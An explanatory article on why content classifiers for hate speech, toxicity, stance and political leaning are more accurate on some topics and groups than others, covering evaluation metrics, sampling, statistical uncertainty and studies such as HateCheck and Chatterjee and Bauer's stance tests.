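# Uneven accuracy of text classifiers across political and social-issue content

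## What do content classifiers do, and what does it mean for their accuracy to be uneven?

A content classifier is a program that gives a text, such as a social media post, one label from a fixed set. The set might be hateful or not hateful; for or against; or left, centre or right. Platforms and publishers use the labels to decide which posts to remove, hide or pass to a human moderator. Researchers use them as data, for example to estimate what share of the discussion about an election is hostile, or to compare how newspapers cover the same event.

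Every classifier makes mistakes. Its accuracy is uneven when it makes them more often on particular kinds of post, such as those about abortion or those by one community of users. A single overall score then reflects its accuracy on some kinds of post but not on others.

### The labelling tasks

A comment like "Nobody asked you, you clown" is called toxic, a term popularized by Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a conversation. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and closes at the end of 2026.

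Hate speech overlaps with toxicity but is not the same. It attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or sexuality, and it can contain no swearing, as in "Don't rent to Muslims, they all steal." According to Hartmann and colleagues, studies have often used toxicity scores to measure hate speech without mentioning the difference.

Stance is whether a text is for, against or neutral toward a named target, which may be a person, a policy or a group. The sentence "The carbon tax hurts, and we should have passed it ten years ago" has a negative tone but a favourable stance toward the carbon tax. The same sentence is against the politicians who held the tax up. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) distinguishes stance from sentiment, the overall positive or negative tone of a text, by this dependence on the target.

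Political leaning classification places a text on a left–right scale: "Tax cuts for the rich, crumbs for the nurses" would usually be labeled "left". In *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026) distinguish ideology from stance by scope. An ideology is a stable system of ideas that a group shares across topics, whereas a stance concerns one target and varies from person to person. The labels left, center and right are a crude record of ideology because one text can support the left on one matter and the right on another, as Volf and Simko (2025) point out in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*. Nonpolitical texts have no leaning, so Volf and Simko recommend filtering them out first with a separate classifier.

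Issue detection identifies the political or social matter a post is about. "They're scrapping mortgage tax relief in April, thanks for nothing" could be labeled as housing or taxation. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026), which labels speeches from 28 European parliaments, chooses the policy area over the policy instrument, so under its rule the label would be housing. For social media, *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) adapted its list of issues from the Comparative Agendas Project, a widely used catalogue of policy topics, and added a "Non-Political" label.

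Misinformation detection looks for false or misleading claims, such as "My cousin's a nurse and she's seen the tracking chip in the vaccine." One method compares posts with claims already known to be false. Choi (2026), in *Angry but Accurate*, matched each of 15,374 false claims about COVID-19 with its 100 most relevant tweets, then used a classifier to label each tweet as supporting, opposing or neutral toward the claim. This is stance detection with a false claim as the target, and it cannot catch a falsehood that is missing from the list. The other method is to ask a language model directly. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used a model to score how misleading each post was from 0 to 1, with instructions to count missing context, unverified claims and satire that a reader might take as fact as misleading.

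### Two ways to build a classifier, and the labels that judge it

The older way is training. A developer collects posts that already carry labels, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal weights until its output matches them. The result does one task with one set of labels, and it works best on texts like those in the training set. Volf and Simko tested one published leaning classifier on the collection behind its training, short statements that the language model GPT-4 had written, and it scored 82 out of 100. On news articles it scored 17. (The score is F1, explained below.)

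The newer way is to give a general language model an instruction in plain words, such as "Is this post for, against or neutral toward the carbon tax?" The model estimates the probability of each possible next word. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) explains that this turns labelling into text completion, and that the most likely completion may not be the correct label. The method needs no training posts, but the wording of the instruction matters a good deal. In the guide's example, a model rated how specific students' study goals were. With a basic instruction, its agreement with experts on ten conversations was 0.222, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Revising the instruction eventually raised agreement to 0.894.

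Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, tested nine instructed models on 34 classification tasks from political science. The four best models averaged between 0.647 and 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1, too close to rank reliably. Scores varied far more by task than by model. Commercial models averaged 0.70 on simple tasks and 0.57 on complex ones, such as those with many labels. Hilbig also notes that a trained classifier may be cheaper and more reliable where a large labelled collection and a fixed set of labels exist.

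Testing either kind of classifier requires a set of posts with known answers, called gold labels. Human annotators usually assign these labels by following written instructions, but some datasets use shortcuts. In the collections that Volf and Simko gathered, many news articles are labeled with the leaning of the outlet that published them, tweets by politicians are labeled with their author's party, and GPT-4 labeled the statements it wrote.

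Some "gold" labels, the human annotations used to measure accuracy, are less reliable than the name suggests. Annotators disagree about hate speech, and Fang and colleagues warn against expecting a model to match labels on which annotators reached only moderate agreement. Annotators' instructions can also differ from the published definition. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues report that its annotation scheme required only one of the two. Test sets can also lose their hardest cases. Annotators for *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* could mark a speech "do not know", which discarded it. A classifier's accuracy is therefore its agreement with particular annotators, following particular instructions, on the texts that were kept.

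### Counting the errors

Suppose annotators have labelled 1,000 posts and found 100 of them hateful. The base rate, the true share of posts in the category, is 10%. A classifier then labels the same posts:

| | Gold label: hateful | Gold label: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier: hateful** | 80 | 40 |
| **Classifier: not hateful** | 20 | 860 |

The 40 harmless posts that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the false positive rate is 40 out of all 900 harmless posts, or 4.4%. The 20 hateful posts that it missed are false negatives, and the false negative rate is 20 out of all 100 hateful posts, or 20%. For a platform, a false positive can mean removing a legitimate post, and a false negative can mean leaving abuse up.

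Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, here 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. It sounds better than it is, since a program that flagged nothing whatever would score 90%. Two other measures therefore concentrate on the category of interest. Precision is the share of flagged posts that belonged there: 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier found: 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 combines them in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of two numbers:

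F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.73

The same calculation for the "not hateful" label gives 0.97. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so here it is 0.85. It can also hide a low score on one label. Choi's three-label misinformation classifier had a macro-F1 of about 0.80, with 0.89 on neutral tweets and 0.75 on tweets that opposed a false claim.

F1 changes with the base rate, which can make comparisons misleading. If the classifier in the table keeps the same two error rates but is given 1,000 posts of which only 20 are hateful, it finds 16 of them and wrongly flags about 44 others. Precision falls to 27% and F1 to 0.40. Someone who compared the two sets of posts by F1 would conclude that the classifier was far worse on the second, although it is no more likely to misjudge a hateful post or a harmless one.

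For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025, *Balanced Accuracy*) prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each label, which does not depend on the base rate. In the table it is 0.88. They compare two classifiers on 1,000 items, 83 of which broke a rule. Classifier A caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 items, while Classifier B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75. Collot and colleagues call A the better choice because they want to compare how often different systems break rules. A moderator who is more worried about wrongful removals could reasonably choose B.

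Many classifiers produce a score instead of a label, and somebody must then pick a threshold above which the system flags a post. If two hateful posts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.7 flags only the first hateful post and misses the second. A threshold of 0.3 catches both hateful posts but also flags a harmless one. Lowering the threshold generally raises recall but lowers precision. Researchers have often used 0.7 for Perspective, frequently without reporting it, as Hartmann and colleagues complain.

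AUC ("area under the curve") avoids the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random post in the category scores higher than a random post outside it. The four posts above make four such pairs, and the hateful post scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75; random scores would give 0.5 on average. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) recommends AUC for this reason, but also shows why computing it separately for each group is not enough. For example, a classifier might score posts mentioning gay people 0.9 when hateful and 0.6 when harmless, and other posts 0.5 and 0.1. The AUC within each group is 1, because every hateful post scores higher than every harmless one. Yet a single threshold of 0.55 flags the harmless posts that mention gay people and misses the hateful posts that don't.

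### One average, several slices

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 posts, 800 about the economy and 200 about abortion. It gets 95% of the economy posts right (760) and 70% of the abortion posts right (140), so its overall accuracy is 90%. That overall figure doesn't show that the classifier mislabels 30% of the abortion posts, which are a fifth of the sample but account for 60 of the 100 errors.

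The 90% is also less of a fact about the classifier than it appears. If a court ruling pushed abortion up to 600 posts in 1,000, overall accuracy would drop to 80% with no change to the program. Anyone who wants to know how it does on abortion has to score those posts separately. Such a subset is a slice, and reporting results slice by slice as well as overall is disaggregated evaluation. (Small slices will differ somewhat by chance alone.)

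A classifier's accuracy on one subset of content doesn't show the direction of its errors. A stance classifier might label a supportive post neutral, which loses some information, or label it opposed, which is a stance reversal. Chatterjee and Bauer (2026), in *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, measured reversals on tweets about five targets, including abortion and Hillary Clinton. One of their classifiers labeled 29.3% of "for" tweets as "against" and 12.8% of "against" tweets as "for". The effect of such errors on a count of opinion depends on how many tweets are on each side. With 100 tweets for a target and 100 against, reversals alone would move about 29 tweets out of the "for" column and 13 into it, making the target look less popular than it was. With 100 for and 300 against, they would move about 29 out and 38 in, making it look more popular than it was.

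Slices come in several kinds, which are easy to confuse because one post can belong to all of them. Suppose a Muslim woman writes in a thread about immigration, "My neighbour told me again that Muslims should go home. I was born here." The post is about immigration, its author belongs to a particular community, and the hostility she describes targets Muslims, although she attacks nobody. If a classifier flags her post as hate speech, the error lowers its measured accuracy on an issue slice, an author slice and a target-group slice, and the cause could lie in any of them. Perhaps immigration threads in the training data were full of abuse, her community's way of writing was rare there, or the word "Muslims" alone was enough to raise the score.

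A reader can often work out a post's issue and target group from the text, but identifying the author's community usually requires a profile, a survey answer or a guess from dialect. Errors on posts *by* a group tend to silence it, while missed attacks *on* a group leave it exposed, and the same people can suffer both harms. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English and also under-detects hate against marginalised groups.

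A classifier's average accuracy can hide a gap between target groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models on HateCheck, a set of sentences built from templates so that the same sentence appears with seven different target groups. The models had similar overall balanced accuracy, between 0.953 and 0.966. But one of them, Hy4, missed 32 hateful sentences about women, including "Women are just so sickening." It labelled those same sentences hateful when they named any of the other six groups.

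## How are gaps between topics measured, and when is a gap real?

Scoring each target group separately revealed Hy4's failures on sentences about women. Doing the same for political issues takes five steps: choosing the topics, sampling posts for each one, labelling them, picking a metric, and estimating how much of the difference chance could explain. A mistake at any step can produce a false gap between topics or hide a real one.

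In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) discuss the choices involved in such evaluations, using face recognition as their running example. They distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for gaps, from confirmatory ones, which test a stated hypothesis. Scoring a stance classifier on twenty issues and finding that it does worst on abortion would be exploratory. Confirming that finding would mean scoring the classifier on new abortion posts. Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory.

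### Choosing slices and drawing posts

Measuring a classifier's accuracy on a topic requires a rule for which posts belong to that topic, and the rule can be wrong. Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* that keyword searches for posts about race or disability also return posts about chess that mention "black" and posts about software updates that mention "disabled". If a fifth of the posts collected for race are about chess, the classifier's measured accuracy on race is partly its accuracy on chess. Hemmatian and colleagues collected 527 million Reddit posts about six social distinctions, such as race and body weight. Trained coders checked random samples and, for every distinction, judged fewer than 10% of the posts irrelevant. This check doesn't measure how many relevant posts the searches missed. A post about race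 that uses none of the usual words may well be harder to classify than one that does.

Slices also shrink fast when evaluators combine attributes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from hospital records, in which a test set of 5,000 patients contained 620 women over 80 but only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Evaluators tend to drop groups that small or merge them into "other", so a classifier can fail on one without anybody noticing.

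The posts in each slice should be a random sample of the posts the classifier will face. Posts that a platform's moderators have already reviewed are convenient but rarely random, since most reached a moderator because a user complained or a program flagged them. Collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrated this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated for satisfaction. They drew samples in which responses users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others. As the samples grew, the error bars shrank, but the estimated average satisfaction stayed wrong.

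Random sampling yields few examples when the category is rare. If 2% of posts about taxation are hateful, a random sample of 500 contains about ten hateful posts, and the false negative rate is estimated from those ten. Evaluators therefore often oversample the posts that a classifier flagged, then weight the results back to the true proportions.

The weights can make estimated recall unstable. Suppose a classifier flags 200 of 10,000 posts, and annotators check 100 flagged posts and 100 unflagged ones. They find that 90 of the flagged posts are hateful, which implies 180 among all 200 flagged. If they find no hateful posts among the 100 unflagged ones, estimated recall is 100%. If they find one, it represents 98 unflagged posts, and estimated recall drops to 65%.

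### Labelling the posts

Barocas and colleagues warn that a disaggregated evaluation is meaningless, however carefully designed, when the gold labels are wrong in unknown ways. Wrong labels are a particular problem when comparing topics because annotators may apply a rule more strictly to one topic than to another. If they label harsh criticism of immigration policy as hateful but not equally harsh criticism of tax policy, a classifier that treats both alike will appear less accurate on one of the topics. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* that even careful annotators disagree about subjective categories, which limits how high any classifier can score.

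Checking a classifier against a second classifier is cheaper, but two programs can give very different results. Hemmatian and colleagues ran three sentiment tools on the same posts, and the share labelled negative ranged from 20% to 64% across the tools.

### Picking the metric

Precision and F1 fall with the base rate even when both error rates stay the same, as in the earlier example with 20 hateful posts in 1,000. If *b* is the base rate, then:

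precision = *b* × recall ÷ (*b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × false positive rate)

A comparison of topics by F1 can therefore come out backwards. Take 1,000 posts on each of two topics:

| | Immigration | Taxation |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 300 | 50 |
| False negative rate | 30% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 4% |
| Precision | 75% | 51% |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Both of the classifier's error rates are lower on taxation than on immigration, yet its F1 is also lower on taxation. If it had the same error rates on the immigration posts as on taxation, its F1 on immigration would be 0.85.

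Evaluators should therefore report both the false positive rate and the false negative rate for each slice next to any F1, because a classifier can wrongly flag posts equally often on two topics but miss far more abuse on one. Barocas and colleagues add that small rates are easy to misread. In their example, a system has a false negative rate of 1% for women and 10% for non-binary people, so it misses non-binary people ten times as often even though the difference is only 9 points.

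Even these rates need interpreting. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that the best possible predictor will generally score differently on different groups because the groups' data differ. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of plain posts right and 65% of sarcastic ones, whatever the topic. If 10% of posts about roads are sarcastic, its accuracy on roads is 92%. If half of the posts about an election are sarcastic, its accuracy there is 80%. The 12-point gap is real for the people posting about the election, but it comes from the sarcasm rather than the topic.

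Pfohl and colleagues propose reweighting all the posts until their mix matches the slice's, here half sarcastic, and comparing the reweighted score with the slice's own. If both are 80%, the mix accounts for the gap. If the reweighted score is 80% but the election slice scores 70%, the mix leaves 10 points unexplained. Even when the mix accounts for the gap, the classifier may still be flawed. It may handle sarcasm badly only because its training data contained little of it, and reweighting can't show whether that is the cause or whether nobody could decode the sarcasm.

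### How far chance can push a score

A classifier's measured accuracy varies somewhat from one sample of posts to another. The usual 95% interval for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* posts is *p* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 50 posts and 80% accuracy, that is about 11 points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many posts. Narrowing it to 3 points either way at 80% accuracy takes about 683.

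This formula is unreliable for small slices. If a classifier gets ten posts out of ten right, the formula gives 100% plus or minus zero, which is far too certain for ten posts. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives 72% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that standard error bars are usually much too narrow on small test sets.

The formula also assumes that the posts are independent. Replies in one thread share a subject and often a joke, so a classifier may get them all right or all wrong together. If this happened in every thread, 50 posts from five threads would carry only as much information as five posts. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing language models, cites a similar problem with repeated answers to the same question, where error bars that account for the repetition can be more than three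 times as wide as those that don't.

The uncertainty in a gap between two topics comes from both scores. If a classifier scores 85% on 100 posts about gun control and 75% on 100 posts about abortion, the gap is 10 points, give or take 11, so the true gap could be zero. Testing 100 posts per topic would miss a true 10-point gap more than half the time, while testing about 250 per topic would detect it four times out of five.

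Looking at many slices makes chance gaps larger, because the evaluator's eye goes to the best and the worst. The table assumes a classifier that is exactly 80% accurate on every topic:

| Posts per slice | 95% interval for one slice | Gap that counts as significant between two slices chosen in advance | Average best-to-worst gap among ten slices, by chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | 16 points | 17 points |
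| 100 | ±8 points | 11 points | 12 points |
| 200 | ±6 points | 8 points | 9 points |
| 683 | ±3 points | 4 points | 5 points |

With ten slices of 50 posts, an evaluator will typically find a gap of about 17 points between the best topic and the worst even when the classifier is equally accurate on every topic. The gap will usually pass a significance test meant for comparing two slices. To keep false alarms to 5%, the evaluator would have to ignore any best-to-worst gap under about 25 points or retest the two topics on new posts.

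Real gaps can also go undetected in small samples. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a gap of 15 points about 9% of the time when the smaller group had 5 cases, and about 95% of the time when it had 120. Detecting smaller gaps takes far more data. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits medical risk models, found that a 5-point gap in error rates went undetected in about a quarter of simulations even with 8,000 patients per group, while the median group in its benchmark had 308.

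Some slices are so small that no result could be statistically significant, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows. Suppose a platform removes half of all posts, including all four posts from one community. Chance alone would produce that result one time in sixteen, or 6%, which misses the usual 5% cutoff, and no worse outcome is possible. Even on 40 posts, finding no significant difference is not evidence that a classifier treats a topic fairly. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling slices that are too small to test unresolved and publishing their counts and intervals. Where the evaluator suspects harm, it recommends examining how the system makes its decisions.

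### Estimating small slices by pooling

When labelling more posts is too expensive, an evaluator can use results from other slices to steady a small one. Scoring each small group separately tends to exaggerate the differences between them, as *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) notes for health data. Pooling methods pull each score toward what the other slices suggest, and they pull harder when the slice is small:

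estimate = *w* × (slice's own score) + (1 − *w*) × (score predicted from the other slices)

Here *w* = *A* ÷ (*A* + *s*²), where *s*² is the sampling variance of the slice's score and *A* measures how much true accuracy varies between slices beyond what the prediction captures. Suppose accuracy typically varies by 5 points around 80%, and a classifier scores 60% on 20 posts about gun control. Then *w* is 0.24 and the estimate is 75%. If the 60% came from 500 posts, *w* would be 0.89 and the estimate would be 62%.

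*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on language models' answers to multiple-choice datasets, including Toxigen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements. The approach reduced mean squared error by 30% on average compared with scoring each slice alone, and the intervals were about 20% narrower. Herlihy and colleagues instead fitted a regression in which data from groups that share a trait, such as age, inform each other's estimates. The gains were greatest for groups of 25 or fewer.

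Pooling introduces bias. If the classifier in the example really is 60% accurate on gun control, the pooled estimate of 75% hides most of the problem. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) reports that, in simulated school assessments, heavy pooling increased the error for very small groups when they differed from the data they were pooled with. This is a problem when looking for uneven accuracy, because the aim is to find the topics that differ from the rest.

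Kawano and colleagues estimated one language model's accuracy on 34 kinds of task from a tenth of the questions, about 27 per task. Scoring each task separately gave a typical error of 8.2 points, and pulling the scores toward a common average barely reduced it on its own. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also grouped related tasks and used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly.

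Another source of extra information is a language model that checks every post, with people checking a random sample to correct the model's estimate. Suppose the model estimates that a classifier labelled 90% of 2,000 abortion posts correctly. On 100 of those posts that people also check, the model marks 92 labels as correct and people mark 84. The model overestimates accuracy by 8 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 82%. The same method can correct research estimates built on classifier labels. The correction works only as well as the extra information it uses. In Kawano and colleagues' test, applying it at full strength with a poor predictor raised the error from 8.2 points to 10.6. They recommend estimating how much weight to give the predictor.

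### Functional tests

Real posts on different topics differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to find the cause of a gap. Functional tests avoid this by using short constructed sentences that each isolate one ability. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) brought this method from software engineering to hate speech. Its 29 tests contain 3,728 sentences and draw on earlier research and interviews with 21 staff members of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hate in different forms, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants". Most sentences are made from templates filled with each target group in turn, so a difference in score between groups on these sentences can only come from the group's name.

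HateCheck revealed failures that ordinary scores had missed. One classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.71 on tweets like those in its training data, but it correctly classified only 35% of HateCheck's template sentences that named women, compared with at least 69% for every other group. Perspective was right about 80% of the time for each group, but it labelled 96% of sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" as hateful, along with most sentences that quoted hate to condemn it. Newer language models such as Hy4 score far higher overall, but HateCheck's sentences have been public for years and may have been in the models' training data.

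Functional tests cannot measure how often a classifier errs on real posts, because their mix of sentences is artificial. In HateCheck, for example, over two-thirds of the sentences are hateful. On the full set, Perspective got 77% right and SiftNinja, another commercial service that rarely flagged anything, got 33%. If only 5% of the sentences had been hateful, the same error rates on hateful and harmless sentences would have given Perspective 50% and SiftNinja 83%. Neither pair of figures predicts accuracy on a platform, because HateCheck's harmless sentences are deliberately tricky.

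Röttger and colleagues also left out cases without a clear answer, including humour, because whether a joke is hateful depends on values, and anything that needs a conversation for context. They then dropped 173 sentences after annotators disagreed about some of them. Passing the tests therefore shows only that a classifier lacks certain weaknesses. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, also omits slurs that a group has reclaimed, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. In the original HateCheck, all four classifiers misjudged most of the sentences containing such slurs.

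### A worked example: Pew's tweet classifier

In 2022 the Pew Research Center labelled 3.4 million tweets by candidates for US office with 16 topics. Its researchers gave a general language model a short description of each topic, checked the output by hand, and adjusted the wording and threshold until each topic reached at least 95% accuracy and 0.75 on both F1 and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. Because some topics were rare, the researchers scored each topic on a stratified sample and weighted the results by how common the topic was.

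Accuracy alone is misleading when a category is rare. Pew's classifier was more accurate on race (98.3%) than on guns (97.5%), but its F1 was lower on race (0.795) than on guns (0.895). It made roughly one error for every two race tweets it correctly found, and about one for every four gun tweets. Immigration had the highest F1, at 0.985.

Pew didn't meet some of the standards above when it validated the labels. It didn't publish the number of tweets behind each topic's score or any confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between topics is due to chance. If the samples that guided the adjustments also produced the final scores, those scores are somewhat too high. A third researcher approved 96% of a random sample of the model's labels, but people are more likely to agree with a label they are shown than to choose the same one independently. Pew also used the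 labels to compare how the two parties discuss each issue, but it scored each topic for both parties together, so the scores wouldn't show whether the classifier recognised Democrats' tweets about race more often than Republicans'.

Pew then classified whether tweets that mentioned a politician or party agreed with them, and tested this on 123 tweets. Accuracy was 88.6%, plus or minus 6 points. If those tweets had been split evenly among Joe Biden, Donald Trump and the two parties, each would have had about 30, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

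## How much does accuracy differ between political issues?

Pew scored its stance classifier on four targets together, which could hide large differences between them. Chatterjee and Bauer scored theirs separately on Hillary Clinton, feminism, atheism, abortion and climate change. They trained their classifiers on 2,814 tweets and tested them on 1,249 others, all from a 2016 contest in the SemEval series, in which research teams test language software on shared data. Each tweet is labeled as being for one target, against it, or neither.

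They compared several versions of RoBERTa, an open language model from 2019 that can be trained further for particular tasks. They trained the plain version further on the tweets alone. They first trained the news-trained version on 339,215 news articles, to fill in hidden words and to give articles with the same political leaning similar representations. They also trained the version with extra signals to predict each article's themes and how positive or negative its tone was. The theme and tone labels came from GDELT, a database that codes news coverage automatically.

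The table gives scores out of 100. Each is the average of F1 for the "for" label and F1 for the "against" label.

| Target | Plain | News-trained | Extra signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 73.7 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| Atheism | 62.2 | 56.9 | 61.0 |
| Feminism | 57.4 | 58.0 | 58.4 |
| Abortion | 56.6 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Climate change | 44.4 | 44.7 | 45.2 |
| All five together | 70.8 | 70.3 | 71.5 |
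| Donald Trump (absent from training) | 19.9 | 34.5 | 30.8 |

The news-trained version scored nearly 24 points higher on Clinton than on climate change. Clinton came first and climate change last in all ten sets of scores that Chatterjee and Bauer published, so the top and bottom of the ranking look stable. The middle doesn't look stable, because scores on atheism ranged from 50.5 to 67.2 depending on the version. Scores also varied between training runs of the same version, with a standard deviation of 11 points for the news-trained version on Clinton.

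### How an overall score can beat every issue score

The news-trained version scored 70.3 on all five targets together, higher than its score on any one of them. This can happen because the overall score is calculated from all the tweets at once rather than by averaging the issue scores, and pooling the tweets changes how rare each label is.

Suppose that 90 of 100 climate tweets are for and 10 against, while 10 of 100 abortion tweets are for and 90 against. A program ignores the text and always answers "for" on climate and "against" on abortion:

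| | Climate | Abortion | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for the "for" label | 95 | 0 | 90 |
| F1 for the "against" label | 0 | 95 | 90 |
| Average | 47 | 47 | 90 |

On climate, the program never identifies an opponent, so one of its two F1 scores is zero. But across both issues, it correctly labels 90 of the 100 supporters and 90 of the 100 opponents, so it scores 90 without using the text of any tweet.

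A real classifier can do something similar by learning which opinion is most common on each target. The climate scores in the first table fit that pattern, because a classifier that scored about 90 on the "for" label and zero on the "against" label would average 45. This is an inference, since Chatterjee and Bauer don't publish the number of tweets on each side of each issue. If it is right, the classifier may not mislabel climate tweets any more often than others, but it would still miss the few tweets on the less common side.

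The same thing happened in a test of political leaning on MITweet, a collection of tweets labelled left, centre or right on twelve political issues. Plain RoBERTa scored 50.7 overall but lower on each issue, from 17.6 on church–state relations to 49.4 on economic equality. Judging how well a classifier handles one issue requires that issue's score and its mix of labels, because the overall score isn't necessarily an upper or lower bound.

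### Extra training moved the errors around

The extra signals raised the news-trained version's score on all five targets, by 5.2 points on abortion and 4.1 on atheism but by less than a point on climate and feminism. Some of this gain only made up for losses caused by the news training. The version with extra signals scored higher than plain RoBERTa on abortion, feminism and climate but lower on atheism and Clinton. Its overall gain over the news-trained version was 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.7, so it could be due to chance.

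Total stance reversals stayed almost the same, at 17.7% and 17.8%, but their direction changed. The share of "for" tweets misclassified as "against" fell from 29.3% to 24.1%, while the share of "against" tweets misclassified as "for" rose from 12.8% to 15.2%. The two classifiers would therefore give different estimates of how many people support each target, which the total alone would not show.

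Chatterjee and Bauer found a similar trade between news outlets. They trained the same models to find sentences with loaded wording in articles by Fox News, HuffPost and the *New York Times*. The table gives the share of loaded sentences that each version missed:

| Outlet | Plain | News-trained | Extra signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 57.2% | 51.6% | 45.4% |
| HuffPost | 43.8% | 52.4% | 37.1% |
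| *New York Times* | 39.2% | 52.7% | 36.9% |

The news-trained version performed almost equally well on the three outlets, but only because it got worse on two of them. Adding the extra signals cut the miss rate by 15.8 percentage points at the *Times* but only 6.2 at Fox, which reopened a gap between the two. If each outlet had published 100 loaded sentences, the news-trained version would find about 48 at Fox and 47 at the *Times*, while the version with extra signals would find about 55 at Fox and 63 at the *Times*. The second version misses fewer loaded sentences at both outlets, but it would make the *Times* look more biased than Fox even though both had published the same number.

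The classifier found more loaded sentences but also raised more false alarms. At the *Times*, the share of ordinary sentences it flagged rose from 11.6% to 15.9%. The exact size of each shift is uncertain because the outlet figures vary across test splits. The miss rate at the *Times*, for example, had a standard deviation of 12 to 17 points across ten splits.

### Targets and issues missing from the training data

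Accuracy fell much further when the training data contained no tweets about the target. Chatterjee and Bauer tested their five-target classifiers on 707 tweets about Donald Trump, and the best version scored 34.5.

That version labelled 51.2% of pro-Trump tweets as against him, but only 2.8% of anti-Trump tweets as for him. Plain RoBERTa made fewer of these reversals but had the lowest score, 19.9, probably because it labelled most of the tweets "neither".

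The leaning test on MITweet gave a similar result. When Chatterjee and Bauer removed an issue from training and tested on it, plain RoBERTa's average score dropped from 50.7 to 27.5. It gave the opposite label to 62.3% of the tweets labeled left or right, which is worse than flipping a coin. The drop varied widely by issue, with the score falling from 49.4 to 47.1 on economic equality and from 45.4 to 19.5 on military force.

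A classifier that scores well on established issues may still fail on a new candidate or controversy. These results come from old English-language tweets, mostly about American politics, and from RoBERTa, a small model by current standards. General language models don't need training posts for each target, so they may handle new issues better.

### Newer language models

Few tests of recent models report stance accuracy for each issue. One appears in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), which used a classifier to label the stance of documents on eight policy issues. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, both reached a macro-F1 of 81 out of 100 against the gold labels.

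Precision averaged 77% across the issues but ranged from 85% on expanding environmental protection to 69% on law and order. Recall averaged 88%, so the most common error was assigning a position where the gold label had none or a different one. Precision could be lower on some issues because they are harder to classify or because they have a lower base rate.

A different test suggests that political topics are harder for language models than social ones. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight open models 30 debate topics and asked whether each was positive or negative toward a named target. The models belonged to two families, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, a measure of a model's size. The table gives the AUC of the largest model in each family, where 0.5 is chance:

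| Kind of topic | Number of topics | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 14 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Economic | 5 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Political | 7 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The other four topics were mixed and had only positive examples, so AUC can't be calculated for them. Larger models did much better than smaller ones on social topics. In the Gemma family, AUC rose with model size from 0.55 to 0.81 on social topics, but only from 0.50 to 0.65 on political topics.

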